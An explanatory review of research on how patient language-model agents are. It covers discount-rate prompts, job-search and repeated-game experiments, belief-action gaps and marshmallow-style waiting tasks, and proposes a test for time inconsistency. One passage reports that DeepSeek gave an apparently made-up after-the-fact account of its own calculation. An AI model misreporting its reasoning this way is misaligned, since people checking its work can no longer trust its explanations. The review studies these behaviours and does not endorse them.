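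Two models that reason before answering, DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini, moved across nearly the whole range. The others moved much less, and some moved in the wrong direction. These two also chose sooner payments when the prompt described a national disaster, and later ones when it told them to act as a finance minister. None of the 12 models gave systematically different answers when answering as a resident of Iran, the United States or Europe.

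A model that becomes more patient when told to is following an instruction, which is usually what its user wants. The models that ignored the instruction were more stable but less useful. Still, the result limits what a measured discount rate can predict, because the rate describes the model's default under one prompt, and an agent's developer could override that default with a sentence in the system prompt.

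### When the model recognises the experiment

DeepSeek's model was the one described earlier that recognised this list as a standard test. On its first attempt, it switched to the later payment when the sooner one fell to 14 cents. Given the same list again, it switched at 16 cents. When the researchers asked why, it replied that it had no "stable internal state" and that both answers were plausible for a person. Qwen3 gave a similar explanation after its switching point moved from 16 cents to 17.

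These differences are larger than they look. If 14 and 16 cents were DeepSeek's points of indifference, they would imply a *k* of about 0.024 and 0.013 per day. Kirby, Petry and Bickel found almost the same difference between heroin patients and a control group, so a researcher who asked the model only once could have put it in either group.

DeepSeek may have made up its account of the calculation afterwards, since it described the step from 14 cents to 20 as an increase of about 30%, when it is 43%. But it also mentioned that people are impatient in the short term and more patient when both options are in the future.

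A model could produce a preference reversal by imitating people. It might choose $100 now over $120 in a week, then switch to the $120 when both payments are delayed by a month, because people tend to. That result would be weak evidence of how the model behaves as an agent. A coding agent deciding whether to run its tests sees no list of payments, so it has no obvious cue to imitate a subject in an economics experiment.

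Imitation can also be inaccurate. When Qwen3-8B played a heroin patient and explained its answers, it chose the later payment on 22 of the 27 questions, writing that waiting might help it stay focused on recovery. It seems to have drawn on advice about how patients should behave, since the real patients discounted later payments more steeply than the control group. Qwen3-4B came closer when it gave one-word answers in the same role. Its *k* was 1.6 times as high as in its ordinary role, while the real patients' *k* was about 1.9 times the control group's.

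Experimenters could reduce this problem by avoiding familiar sums and wording, or by replacing money with something that matters within the agent's task. For example, an agent could choose between a partial fix now and a complete one ten steps later. If its choices followed the same discount curve as its answers about money, imitation would be a less likely explanation for both.

### Instability and time inconsistency

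These results all show that a model's patience varies with context, but none of them shows time inconsistency, which requires a change tied to the passage of time. When a model refuses $620 while explaining itself but accepts a similar offer when answering in one word, its choice has changed with the answer format and could change back in the next prompt.

Random variation produces as many switches to the sooner reward as to the later one. If an agent chooses the later reward 70% of the time, both in advance and when the sooner reward is due, it will switch to the sooner reward in 21% of runs (0.7 × 0.3) and to the later one in another 21%.

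Now suppose the chance of choosing the later reward falls from 70% in advance to 50% when the sooner reward is due. The agent then switches to the sooner reward in 35% of runs and to the later one in 15%. This 20-percentage-point difference is the evidence of time inconsistency. A single run isn't enough to detect it, because either agent could give the same pair of answers.

Instability can turn into time inconsistency if the context changes in a regular way during a task. GPT-4 chose the later reward about twice as often when it explained its decisions. An agent with the same tendency might write a careful plan at step 5 and then choose its action at step 200 without any explanation. In run after run, it would act less patiently than it had planned, and nothing it had learned in between would account for the change. That meets the definition of time inconsistency, but the cause would be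 whether the agent explains its choice, not a present bias in its preferences. Having it reason before each important action might fix the problem. The same remedy could make Qwen3-4B act less patiently, since that model became less patient when it explained itself.

An agent's context also changes as its transcript grows. Rios-Sialer and colleagues used only single prompts, and they warn that a model's internal representations may shift over a longer conversation. To check for this, an experimenter could offer an agent a smaller reward at step 100 or a larger one at step 110, and ask for its preference at step 0 and again at step 100. The experimenter would have to keep the wording, the order of the options and the answer format the same. If, over many runs, the agent preferred the larger reward at step 0 and the smaller one at step 100, it would be time-inconsistent.

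To find out why, the experimenter could then ask, still at step 100, about the same rewards at steps 200 and 210. If the agent was patient about those, the nearness of the first reward must have caused the change. If it was impatient about them too, the hundred steps of text had probably made it less patient about everything, and a shorter or cleaner transcript might restore its original choice.

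## Job search and repeated games: separating impatience from poor planning

In a task with several rounds, an agent repeatedly weighs what it can have now against what it might get by continuing. Researchers can infer a discount factor δ from these decisions, which is the weight the agent puts on income one round away. (Goli and Singh used δ for a yearly rate.) But an agent that plans badly also tends to settle for too little too soon, so its mistakes can look like impatience.

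### From a wage threshold to a discount factor

The standard example is a job search model that the economist John McCall published in 1970. An unemployed worker gets one random wage offer a day from a known range. If the worker accepts, they earn that wage every day from then on. Otherwise, they earn nothing that day and get a new offer the next. The best policy is to set a threshold and accept the first offer above it.

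Suppose offers are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A job at wage *w* is worth w + δw + δ²w + …, or w/(1 − δ). If *w* is the threshold, refusing it must be worth exactly as much. Tomorrow's offer will be better with probability 1 − w, and will then average (1 + w)/2. Otherwise it will be worse, and the worker will be in a position worth the same as a job at *w*. The average over both cases is (1 − w)(1 + w)/2 + w², or (1 + w²)/2, and it comes a day late. So

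w/(1 − δ) = δ × [(1 + w²)/2] / (1 − δ)

and therefore

δ = 2w/(1 + w²)

| Lowest acceptable wage | Implied δ per day |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 0.63 | 0.90 |
| 0.94 | 0.998 |

The last row roughly corresponds to GPT-4's discount rate of 119% per year. A worker that patient would refuse 94% of offers. A worker who simply accepted any above-average offer would appear to value future rewards a fifth less for each day of delay.

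Every day of this search is the same as the one before, so a worker with a constant δ never changes their threshold. Suppose an agent refuses everything below 0.63 on day 1 but accepts 0.5 on day 20. Applying the formula to each day would suggest that its δ had fallen from 0.9 to 0.8. If the agent had intended on day 1 to keep refusing 0.5, the change would look like time inconsistency.

This reasoning fails if the search has changed. With three days of work left, even a worker who doesn't discount should accept anything above 0.35, then anything above 0.25 the next day, and any offer on the last day. The formula would convert those thresholds into δ values of 0.63, 0.47 and 0.

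Learning can also lower a threshold without making the worker inconsistent. *Bayesian Sequential Search with Censored Observations* (2026) describes a worker who is unsure how good the job market is and becomes more pessimistic with each rejection. In one example, they keep looking after one rejection but stay in their current job after two.

Alternatively, the worker may be wrong about wages, a possibility that *Biases-Informed Job Search Guidance* (2026) adds to McCall's model. A worker with a δ of 0.9 who believes that no offer exceeds 0.8 will accept anything above 0.5. An observer who assumes that the worker knows the true range will infer a δ of 0.8.

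A steady threshold doesn't prove consistency either. Take a naive β–δ worker with δ = 0.9 and β = 0.5. They intend to refuse anything below 0.63 from tomorrow on, which makes continuing to search worth 0.5 × 0.627/0.1, or 3.13, today. A job at *w* is worth *w* × (1 + 0.5 × 9), or 5.5*w*, so they accept anything above 0.57. If tomorrow's offer is 0.6, they will take it, even though today they plan to refuse it. But because their threshold is 0.57 every day, the formula gives a constant δ of 0.86. To catch the inconsistency, an experimenter would have to ask in advance which offers the worker would accept.

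People's search effort provides further evidence, because they make the effort now and benefit later. The economist Paserman estimated a job-search model that allowed for hyperbolic discounting and found a substantial amount of it, especially among workers on low and medium wages.

The formula gives a single answer only because the example fixes everything except δ. As Rust pointed out in 1994, choices alone often can't determine the discount factor outside such examples. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) addresses this problem with assumptions about payoffs. Abbring and Daljord proved in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2018) that several discount factors may fit even if we observe how choices respond when future payoffs change and current ones stay the same.

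Present bias is harder still to identify. *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices* (Heidhues and Strack, 2021) models a person who decides each day, up to a deadline, whether to finish a task whose benefit varies at random. It proves that if the chance of finishing rises towards the deadline, any degree of present bias can explain the timing, given a suitable distribution of benefits. A log of when a coding agent declared its tasks finished would have the same weakness, since nobody knows what finishing was worth to the agent at each step.

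### Language models as job seekers

In the Federal Reserve working paper *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by stating the distribution of offers in the prompt. They tested eight downloadable models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Each model played an unemployed worker who received a benefit and one job offer each day. The prompt included the average offer, the spread of offers, the daily chance of dying and an instruction to maximise lifetime income. It ended with a single offer, which the model had to accept or refuse.

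The researchers repeated the question with a range of offers, and then with different benefits, wages and risks of death. For each combination they looked for a threshold above which the model usually accepted and below which it usually refused. If they found a threshold, they searched for a δ that would make it the best policy, though such a δ might not exist.

| Model | Thresholds found | Thresholds that fit some δ |
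|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 1,080 | 874 (81%) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 (24B) | 1,030 | 736 (71%) |
| Mistral Small 3.2 (24B) | 1,044 | 626 (60%) |
| Phi 4 (14B) | 1,029 | 700 (68%) |
| Phi 4 Reasoning (14B) | 758 | 324 (43%) |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus (14B) | 618 | 273 (44%) |
| OLMo 2 (13B) | 226 | 186 (82%) |
| Mistral v0.3 (7B) | 134 | almost none |

In many of the failures, the model's wage threshold was below the unemployment benefit. No discount factor can justify this, because it means permanently giving up the benefit for a lower wage. The smallest model, Mistral v0.3, accepted nearly every offer. The two versions of Phi 4 trained to reason at length did worse than the ordinary version, so extra reasoning did not reliably improve planning.

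Where a δ existed, its average for each model and prompt was generally between 0.2 and 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3. Cook and colleagues note that these averages are far from the usual estimates for people. In the job version a round is one day, so a δ of 0.8 makes $100 tomorrow worth $80 today. Even the heroin patients in Kirby, Petry and Bickel's study would have valued the same $100 at about $98.

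The models were probably not as impatient as the low estimates suggest. They were instructed to maximise lifetime income, which counts a dollar next month as much as a dollar today if the worker lives to receive it. A model that followed this instruction perfectly would discount future income only for the risk of death. That risk can't explain the low estimates, because the models hardly took it into account. A higher risk should lower the threshold, but it had no detectable effect in seven of the eight models, and the eighth, OLMo 2, raised its threshold.

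A rule of thumb could produce results like these. Suppose a model accepts any offer above the average. With offers between 0 and 1 and an unemployment benefit *b*, the formula for the discount factor becomes

δ = (w − b) / [(1 + w²)/2 − b]

With a threshold of 0.5, the implied δ is 0.8 when there is no benefit, 0.62 when the benefit is 0.3 and 0.44 when it is 0.4. A model that always used this threshold would therefore seem less patient as the benefit rose. A real discount factor shouldn't depend on the benefit, but in four of the seven models for which Cook and colleagues could analyse δ, the estimate was lower when the benefit was higher. Their thresholds also rose somewhat with the benefit, so they were not using exactly this rule.

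A model's estimated patience, δ, should not depend on the story used to present the problem. Many models recognised the job search as McCall's problem, so Cook and colleagues also described it as selling a good or a financial asset. The estimated δ was 0.46 higher in the job version than in the asset version for Mistral Small 3.1, but 0.38 lower for Phi 4. They suggest that knowing the textbook problem makes most models look more patient.

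Attempts to change the models' patience had mixed results. Personas with details such as age, education and attitude to risk explained at most 6% of the variation. Steering the models' activations, along one direction for patience and another for risk tolerance, moved Phi 4's δ over a wide range, up to about 0.85, but did not move Gemma 3's. The two directions had similar effects, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models were responding to delay or to the chance of dying before a better offer came.

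These are small models by current standards, and today's leading models may well solve the problem correctly. The method also can't detect a change in preferences over time, because each prompt contains only one decision.

### Errors that can pass for discounting

Models do face successive decisions in the experiments of Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. Their method estimates a discount factor together with four kinds of imperfect decision-making:

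- One-step planning: on a share ω of decisions, the agent ignores everything after the current round.
- Imprecision: the agent tends to choose better actions but makes mistakes, especially when two actions are close in value.
- Repetition: the agent favours (or avoids) its previous action, whatever it is worth.
- Lapses: on a share ε of decisions, the agent picks at random.

An action's full value is its immediate gain plus δ times the value of the best continuation. Its one-step value is the immediate gain alone. For either kind of value, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(λ × value), where λ is the agent's precision, with an adjustment if the action repeats the last one. Writing p_full and p_one for the two sets of probabilities, and *n* for the number of available actions, the chance of action *a* is

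P(a) = (1 − ε) × [(1 − ω) × p_full(a) + ω × p_one(a)] + ε/n

Several of these errors can produce the same behaviour. Suppose an agent can take 5 tokens now, or 3 now and 4 in the next round, and it chooses the patient option 70% of the time. Each explanation in the table predicts this rate. Their predictions differ if the later payment rises from 4 tokens to 40, or if there is no next round and the choice is between 5 tokens and 3.

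| Explanation | Chooses the patient option when it pays 40 later | Chooses 3 tokens over 5 when there is no next round |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting (δ = 0.8) with some imprecision (λ = 0.71) | 100% | 20% |
| More imprecision (λ = 0.42) and no discounting | 100% | 30% |
| One-step planning on 30% of decisions | 70% | 0% |
| Lapses on 60% of decisions | 70% | 30% |

Increasing the later payment separates discounting from one-step planning, because an agent that ignores the next round won't respond to the increase. Removing the next round reveals mistakes that have nothing to do with delay. An experimenter can detect repetition by checking whether the agent's choice depends on what it did in the previous round.

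### Three repeated games

Abels and colleagues varied the stakes and the number of rounds in a similar way. Three models of about 30 billion parameters (Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8) played games of one to five rounds against a scripted partner whose rule they knew. Both players received 10 tokens each round. In a public goods game, contributing a token reduced the player's own earnings but helped the partner. In a collective-risk dilemma, both players could lose part of what they had kept if their contributions fell short of a target. In a common-pool resource dilemma, the players drew on a shared stock that could collapse. Each game also had an environmental outcome, which didn't affect either player's earnings.

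The researchers used 500 versions of each game and repeated 100 of them ten times, which helped them distinguish preferences from random variation. They estimated how much weight each model gave to its own money, its partner's money, inequality between the players and the environment. They compared these weights with estimates from 15 questionnaire-style tests, such as choosing how to divide a sum with someone else.

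The questionnaires did not consistently predict how the models played. Without instructions about what to value, all three models put about equal weight on their own and the other person's money in the questionnaires, but almost all of it on their own in the games. The models also gave the environment a high weight in the questionnaires but almost none in the common-pool game.

The gap remained in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan for, so poor planning and discounting can't fully explain it. The questionnaires covered social and environmental preferences, not patience, but the result is a reason to be cautious about using a model's answers on delayed money to predict how it will act in a task.

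The models followed even explicit instructions unevenly. The table shows the average fitted weights when the prompt told the models to care about only one thing. A model that followed the instruction exactly would score 1 throughout.

| Setting | Told to care only about the environment | Told to care only about money (its own, other people's or both) |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires | 0.95 | 0.63 |
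| Public goods game | 0.88 | 0.98 (average of all three games) |
| Collective-risk dilemma | 0.99 | |
| Common-pool resource dilemma | 0.42 | |

Abels and colleagues estimated a model's preferences and decision errors from its play in one game, then used those estimates, unadjusted, to predict its play in another. These predictions were generally at least as accurate as ones that assumed the model would follow its instructions perfectly.

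The study provides much less evidence about patience. It reports fitted values for the preferences but not for δ or the four kinds of error. Before seeing any choices, the researchers assumed that δ was probably high (0.8 on average) and that one-step planning and lapses were fairly rare (0.2 on average for each). Allowing for imperfect decisions improved the model's predictions of new choices, but none of the simpler versions they tested removed only discounting, so the improvement may have come entirely from the other errors. Abels and colleagues also acknowledge that their method may not uniquely separate what an agent values from how well it decides.

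The method also cannot detect time inconsistency, because it assumes that δ is the same in every round. If an agent had a present bias, it would appear in the fit as something else, perhaps a lower δ or more one-step planning. Researchers could make a small change to the formula by multiplying everything after the current round by a factor β. With five rounds, they could then compare actions that pay off in the next round with actions that pay off four rounds ahead. A β–δ chooser weights those payoffs by βδ and βδ⁴, which would help to separate β from δ.

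*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) had already presented a method for inferring what an agent values while allowing for false beliefs and for naive or sophisticated hyperbolic discounting. In one example, a naive agent heading somewhere else walks past a doughnut shop, not foreseeing that it will want to stop once it is close. A method that assumed constant discounting might conclude that the agent had wanted doughnuts all along. If there was a more direct way to get doughnuts, the agent's route is evidence against that conclusion.

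### Acting against available information

All these methods assume that an agent acts on what it knows, apart from the errors they explicitly allow for. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* with gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model. The model had to cross a grid, collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The prompt showed the whole grid at every step, so the model didn't need to remember anything.

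The researchers used the model's internal activations to estimate where it believed it was, and its moves to estimate how much it valued each position. The belief-action gap is the difference in value between the best available move, given those beliefs, and the move the model made. Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to answer at once and 0.268 when it could reason first.

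These figures are rough because the estimated values predicted only 29% of new moves without reasoning and 45% with it, compared with 25% for guessing among the four directions. Three cases gave more direct evidence. In each, the model tried to walk into a wall but correctly answered a separate question about whether that way was blocked.

The grid contained no smaller, sooner reward, so bumping into a wall can't have been a sign of impatience. But an analyst who fitted a discount factor to the agent's wandering could still conclude that it cared little about distant rewards. Suppose the goal is worth 10 and is ten steps away. If δ is 0.9 per step, moving one step closer is worth 0.74 more than moving one step further away. If δ is 0.5, the difference is only about 0.015, so an imprecise agent would wander almost at random.

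Two steps from the goal, the difference for δ = 0.5 is 3.75, large enough that even a steep discounter should usually head for the goal. If the agent makes mistakes as often there as it does far away, discounting is a poor explanation.

Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the model's reasoning at intervals and made it choose a move. Its choice changed six times on average before settling, typically about halfway through the reasoning. Only 14 of 682 changes coincided with its answers about the current state of the grid switching between right and wrong, so most changes didn't come from correcting a mistake about its surroundings.

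The model also usually switched to its second choice when the researchers inserted a sentence claiming that choice was correct. It did so even in most cases where it had given a probability above 95% to the move it would otherwise have made. A neutral sentence changed its choice only about 10% of the time. A stray remark in the transcript might therefore make an agent abandon a plan without changing how it values the future.

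*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) found a similar gap in a task that does involve giving something up now for a later benefit. An agent repeatedly chose among options with unknown payoffs, so trying an unfamiliar one could reduce its reward now but help it choose better later. In 87% of cases, Google's Gemma 2 27B correctly explained how to make this trade-off, but in 58% of those cases it still chose the best option it had already tried.

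The model's choices alone would suggest that it cares too little about future rewards, but its explanations suggest that it had trouble acting on a method it could describe. Training smaller versions of Gemma 2 on the task's rewards reduced this greediness. Such training might help an agent that knows what to do but fails to do it, including on long tasks, where small errors can build up. It doesn't show whether the agent was impatient to begin with, because rewarding good results could correct either impatience or a failure to act on a known method.

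## Waiting for a second marshmallow over 20 steps

In two studies from Carleton University, agents could wait for a larger reward or take a smaller one at any step. Both studies adapt the Stanford marshmallow experiment of the early 1970s, in which a researcher left a young child alone with a treat and promised a larger reward, typically a second treat, if the child waited for the researcher to return.

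In the Carleton version, an agent can claim one marshmallow, worth 1 point, at any of 20 steps, which ends the run. An agent that waits through all 20 steps gets two marshmallows, worth 2 points. At each step, the prompt includes how many of 20 imaginary minutes have passed, and the agent must answer either "I eat the marshmallow" or "I wait".

The researchers varied four features of the prompt, in all 64 combinations:

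- Age: the agent is a child, an adult or a senior, or has no stated age.
- Appetite: it craves sweets, likes them, is neutral about them, or has no stated attitude.
- Company: it is alone, or it can see what the other agents in its group chose.
- Self-questioning: it may, or must, use a tool for asking itself questions before it answers.

Manakina and colleagues ran the task 19,200 times with one model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. It claimed at the first opportunity in 12.5% of runs and at some point in 24.1%. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, extended the experiment to eight models and 84,540 runs. Agents claimed at the first opportunity in 6.2% of runs and at some point in 17.6%. (The 14,025 early claims are 16.6% of all the runs, so the 17.6% is probably an average that gives each condition equal weight.)

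The two studies probably share data. The smaller one recorded 4,619 early claims by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the larger one classified the reasons for 4,545 early claims by the same model, and both report 15 invalid runs. If they do share data, the larger study extends the smaller one but does not independently confirm it.

### Survival curves and hazard

Both studies use statistics from medicine, where researchers follow patients until some event occurs. A survival curve shows the share of agents still waiting after each step. The hazard at a step is the share of those still waiting who claim at that step. For example, if 6 of 100 agents claim at the start and 1 more at the next step, the survival curve falls to 94% and then 93%, and the hazard is 6% and then 1/94, or about 1.1%.

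In the eight-model study, about 6% of agents stopped waiting at the first decision, and 82% waited to the end. Over the remaining 19 steps, an average of about 0.7% of the agents still waiting gave up at each step, roughly a ninth of the rate at the first decision.

This drop could occur even if no agent became steadier as it waited. Suppose one agent in ten has a 60% chance of claiming at every step and the others never claim. The hazard for the whole group is 6% at the first step, 2.6% at the second and 1.0% at the third, because the agents likely to claim leave early. The Carleton results pool very different prompts, so this effect probably explains part of the early spike.

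### What made agents claim early

To separate the effects of the four features, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the hazard:

ln[h(t) / (1 − h(t))] = α_t + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Here h(t) is the hazard at step *t*, α_t gives each step its own baseline, and each *x* is 1 if the prompt has a given feature and 0 otherwise. The β's are ordinary regression coefficients, not measures of present bias. A feature multiplies the odds of claiming at a step by e^β, its odds ratio.

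| Comparison | Odds ratio, eight models | Odds ratio, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone |
|---|---|---|
| Child, compared with adult | 8.65 | 66.3 |
| Senior, compared with adult | 5.60 | 7.55 |
| Likes sweets, compared with craves them | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Neutral about sweets, compared with craves them | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| No stated attitude, compared with craves them | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Alone, compared with seeing others' choices | 0.99 | 0.78 |
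| Must question itself, compared with may | 1.10 | 1.42 |

The effect of a per-step odds ratio compounds over a run. If an adult has a 0.5% chance of giving in at each of 20 steps, 90% of runs reach the end. Multiplying the odds of giving in by 8.65 raises that chance to about 4.2% per step, and 43% of runs reach the end.

The assigned role had by far the largest effects. When the researchers removed both the age and the attitude to sweets from the prompt, nearly every agent in both studies waited for the second marshmallow. The 17.6% figure therefore depends heavily on how many agents the researchers assigned to be children or sweet-lovers, and it is a poor estimate of how often these models give up without an assigned role.

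An agent told that it is a child who craves sweets may claim early because such a child would. *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior* (2024) had used this tendency deliberately to produce synthetic data about people. It told GPT-4 that it was a child named Janice, of a given age, and offered one candy now or two in two hours. In the Carleton experiment, the agents' stated reasons also fit their roles. Craving was the main reason in 54% of the children's early claims, while the seniors cited costs and benefits in 64% of theirs.

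Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was more likely to claim when it could see other agents' choices, but the study of eight models found no detectable difference overall. Opposite responses from different models may have cancelled out in the average. Even for Gemini, the practical effect was small, with 76.3% of agents waiting to the end when alone and 75.4% when they could see the others. A lower chance of claiming at each step can delay a claim without preventing it, which may be why an odds ratio of 0.78 made so little difference to the share that waited to the end.

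Compulsory self-questioning made agents more likely to claim early in both studies, although Manakina and colleagues had expected it to help them wait. With Gemini, it lowered the share of agents that waited to the end from 77.6% to 74.1%. The researchers suggest that it draws attention to the marshmallow. In follow-ups to the Stanford experiment, children waited less when told to think about how the treat would taste, and longer when told to think about its shape. The analogy with children is speculative, because self-questioning also gives a language model more text to react to, whatever that text is about.

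Six of the eight models are small, and all are more than a year old as of late 2026. Their results also varied widely. GPT-4o mini made only 15 of the classified early claims, Claude 3 Haiku made 267 and Gemini made 4,545, though Gemini probably had about twice as many runs as the other models averaged. A newer model may err in the other direction, by sticking with a goal too long. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) used a different task to test when people and models abandon a goal for a better one, and reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in only 10 of 40 runs.

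### The reasons agents gave

Bogdanov and colleagues used another language model to sort the agents' last thoughts before claiming into seven categories, and two of the researchers checked a sample of 200. Craving accounted for 37% of early claims and weighing costs and benefits for 34%. Craving fell from 43% of claims in the first six steps to 16% in the last six, when weighing costs and benefits accounted for 42% and tiredness or boredom for 20%.

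A language model does not get tired from answering "I wait" 15 times. Bogdanov and colleagues think the models were most likely reproducing the way people talk about self-control. They add that the task may encourage this, because an agent can write that it has waited a long time only once that information is in the prompt.

The study also reports that agents contradicted themselves more when they reasoned more, but the link is very weak. The researchers measured reasoning by the density of words such as "because", "if" and "but", and counted a contradiction when a text contained one statement in favour of waiting and another in favour of eating. The contradiction rate was 0.43% in the quarter of texts with the fewest such words and 1.89% in the quarter with the most. The rank correlation was 0.04, so one measure accounts for less than 0.2% of the variation in the other.

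The measures also overlap, because a writer who mentions both sides will usually need a "but". A thought such as "it would be better to wait, but I'll eat now" isn't necessarily a contradiction, since a person with present bias might say that. The analysis also covers only agents that claimed early, so it can't show whether agents that reasoned more were less likely to wait.

### Why discounting cannot explain a late claim

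An agent in the marshmallow task can wait for a while and then give in, but no fixed discount function produces that pattern. The task is therefore a less natural test for time inconsistency than it looks.

Let D(d) be the weight an agent puts on a reward *d* steps away. At step *t*, claiming is worth 1 point, and waiting to the end is worth

2D(20 − t)

The agent gains nothing by waiting and then claiming a single point, because it could claim the same point now. So it should wait at step *t* only if the discounted value of waiting to the end, 2D(20 − t), is at least 1. One step later, that value is 2D(19 − t). As long as a shorter delay never lowers the weight on a reward, this is no smaller than before, so waiting is still worth at least 1. The same argument applies at every later step, so an agent with a fixed discount function that waits once should wait to the end.

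This holds for exponential, hyperbolic and β–δ discounting alike. The table shows what waiting is worth to four choosers, compared with 1 for claiming.

| Chooser | Step 0 | Step 10 | Step 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, r = 3% per step | 1.10 | 1.48 | 1.94 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.04 per step | 1.11 | 1.43 | 1.92 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.08 per step | 0.77 | 1.11 | 1.85 |
| β–δ, β = 0.6, δ = 1 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

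Only the third chooser claims, and it does so immediately. If it somehow reached step 10, it too would wait to the end.

In this task, the smaller reward is always available immediately, and only the larger one gets closer over time. In the usual choice between two dated payments, both rewards get closer, and a hyperbolic chooser switches to the smaller one when it is close.

Discounting fits a late claim badly, as one of the published examples shows. GPT-4o mini, playing an adult who was neutral about sweets, waited until minute 17 and then ate the marshmallow. A hyperbolic chooser would claim with three steps left only if *k* were above 1/3 per step. With *k* that high, the second marshmallow would have been worth at most 0.26 points at the start, so the agent would have claimed at once.

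Equal tedium at every step wouldn't explain giving up part-way either, because the tedium still to come would shrink as the end approached. The prompt also told the agents how long the wait was and how much of it had passed, so they weren't giving up because its length was unknown. A person who doesn't know how long a wait will last can sensibly give up part-way, because a long wait so far may mean that an even longer one lies ahead.

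### What late claims could mean

Some late claims must be noise. An agent that picked at random on 1.4% of its decisions would claim at 0.7% of steps, which matches the average hazard after the first step. Another kind of noise depends on how close the two options are in value. If the second chooser in the table picked each option with a probability proportional to exp(5 × value), it would claim 36% of the time at step 0 but only 1% at step 19, because by then waiting is worth nearly twice as much as claiming.

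Random choices keep the hazard (the chance that an agent still waiting claims at a given step) constant, and errors in choosing between options of similar value make it fall, so neither should make it rise towards the end. For most of the models, the hazard stayed low after the start. For Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small, a coding model from Mistral, it rose again between steps 14 and 19, even though it should fall as the agents most likely to claim drop out.

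Confusion about the rules might explain a little of this rise, since it appeared mainly in late claims. An agent that believes the 20 minutes are up could naturally answer that it is eating its marshmallow. But this confusion accounted for only 1.6% of early claims overall.

More generally, the agent may give up because it is role-playing. As the transcript fills with reports of minutes passing, a story about someone losing patience becomes a more plausible continuation. If the prompt asked the agent to play a child who craves sweets, an agent that gives up is following its instructions. If the prompt didn't ask for such a character, and the agent reliably chose at step 0 to wait through step 17 but then reliably gave up at step 17, it would meet the definition of time inconsistency. Whatever the cause, its discount function would have changed during the run.

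The Carleton data can't establish this, because the researchers never asked an agent at step 0 what it would choose later. Answering "I wait" at step 0 doesn't commit the agent to anything after that step.

### What early claims could mean

An impatient agent would claim one marshmallow at the first step instead of waiting for two. A hyperbolic discounter does this if its *k* is above 0.05 per step, and an exponential discounter does it if its rate is above about 3.5% per step. An agent that waits must be below the limit for its type of discounting, which leaves a wide range of possible values. The researchers could not narrow this range because they always offered two marshmallows against one.

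Claiming the single marshmallow early does not show time inconsistency either, but it could be the second half of a preference reversal. Suppose the hyperbolic chooser with *k* = 0.08 hears about the task 20 steps before it begins. One marshmallow at the start is then worth 1/2.6, or 0.38, and two at the end are worth 2/4.2, or 0.48, so it plans to wait. When the task begins, it takes the single marshmallow. An experimenter who first asks then sees the impatient choice but not the earlier plan to wait.

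Distrust of the promised reward can produce the same behavior. In *Varieties of trust in preschoolers' learning and practical decisions*, children waited an average of 734 seconds for a second marshmallow in the ordinary version. Children who had first seen someone break commitments waited an average of 535 seconds if the outcome was bad and 394 if it was good. The Carleton prompt promises the second marshmallow outright, but a model may still assume that promises to children, or in experiments, are unreliable.

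Waiting is also ambiguous evidence of a model's preferences. The marshmallow test is well known, so a model has probably read many times that waiting is the admirable choice. After the first few steps, its transcript also contains several "I wait" answers that it could copy.

### A test that could show time inconsistency

Asking the same agent before the task and again when it starts would be a clear improvement, but a changed answer would not be enough to show time inconsistency. Strack and Taubinsky (2026), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, prove that such data rarely rule out a consistent chooser who learned something in between. When the options lie along a single scale and the chooser has one favourite point on it, the data rule this out only if the chooser prefers A to B in advance and then prefers B to A every time.

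They use Read and van Leeuwen's snacks to illustrate the problem. Suppose there is a 20% chance that someone will have overeaten next week and will prefer the healthy snack by 5 units, and an 80% chance that they will prefer the unhealthy one by 1 unit. On average the healthy snack is better by 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1, or 0.2 units, so they order it. A week later, they will switch to the unhealthy snack 80% of the time, even though their preferences are time-consistent.

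The amount of time inconsistency is just as hard to measure. In another of Strack and Taubinsky's examples, a person plans to do half of a job on the first day but does 45% on average when the day comes. β could be as low as 0.15 or as high as 8.17, depending on what the person learned in between and how quickly extra effort becomes unpleasant.

Experimenters have far more control over a language model. They can choose every word it sees between the two choices, and they can copy a run at any step and continue each copy separately. The following design uses both.

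The agent starts on routine work and learns that at step 20 it can take 100 points, or wait until step 40 for more. The results of the work are scripted, identical in every run, and contain no information about whether the points will arrive or what they are worth. The prompt doesn't give the agent an age, an appetite or any other character trait.

At step 0, the experimenter copies the run and asks the copy to choose. The original continues without being asked, so its transcript contains no earlier answer to repeat. At step 20, the experimenter asks the original to choose, using the same wording and answer format. The order of the options is balanced across runs.

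A third group of agents starts with no elapsed steps and chooses between 100 points immediately and the larger sum 20 steps later. Comparing this group with the others separates the effect of having the reward immediately available from the effect of the 20 steps of transcript. The table gives some possible results, as the share of agents that choose the larger sum.

| Asked at step 0 | Asked at step 20 | Fresh agent, reward immediate | Likely explanation |
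|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90% | Consistent on this pair of rewards |
| 90% | 60% | 60% | The smaller reward is more attractive once it is immediate |
| 90% | 60% | 90% | The intervening steps changed the choice |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | Noise, or a stable mixture of choices |

Both middle rows show time inconsistency, but only the second row looks like present bias.

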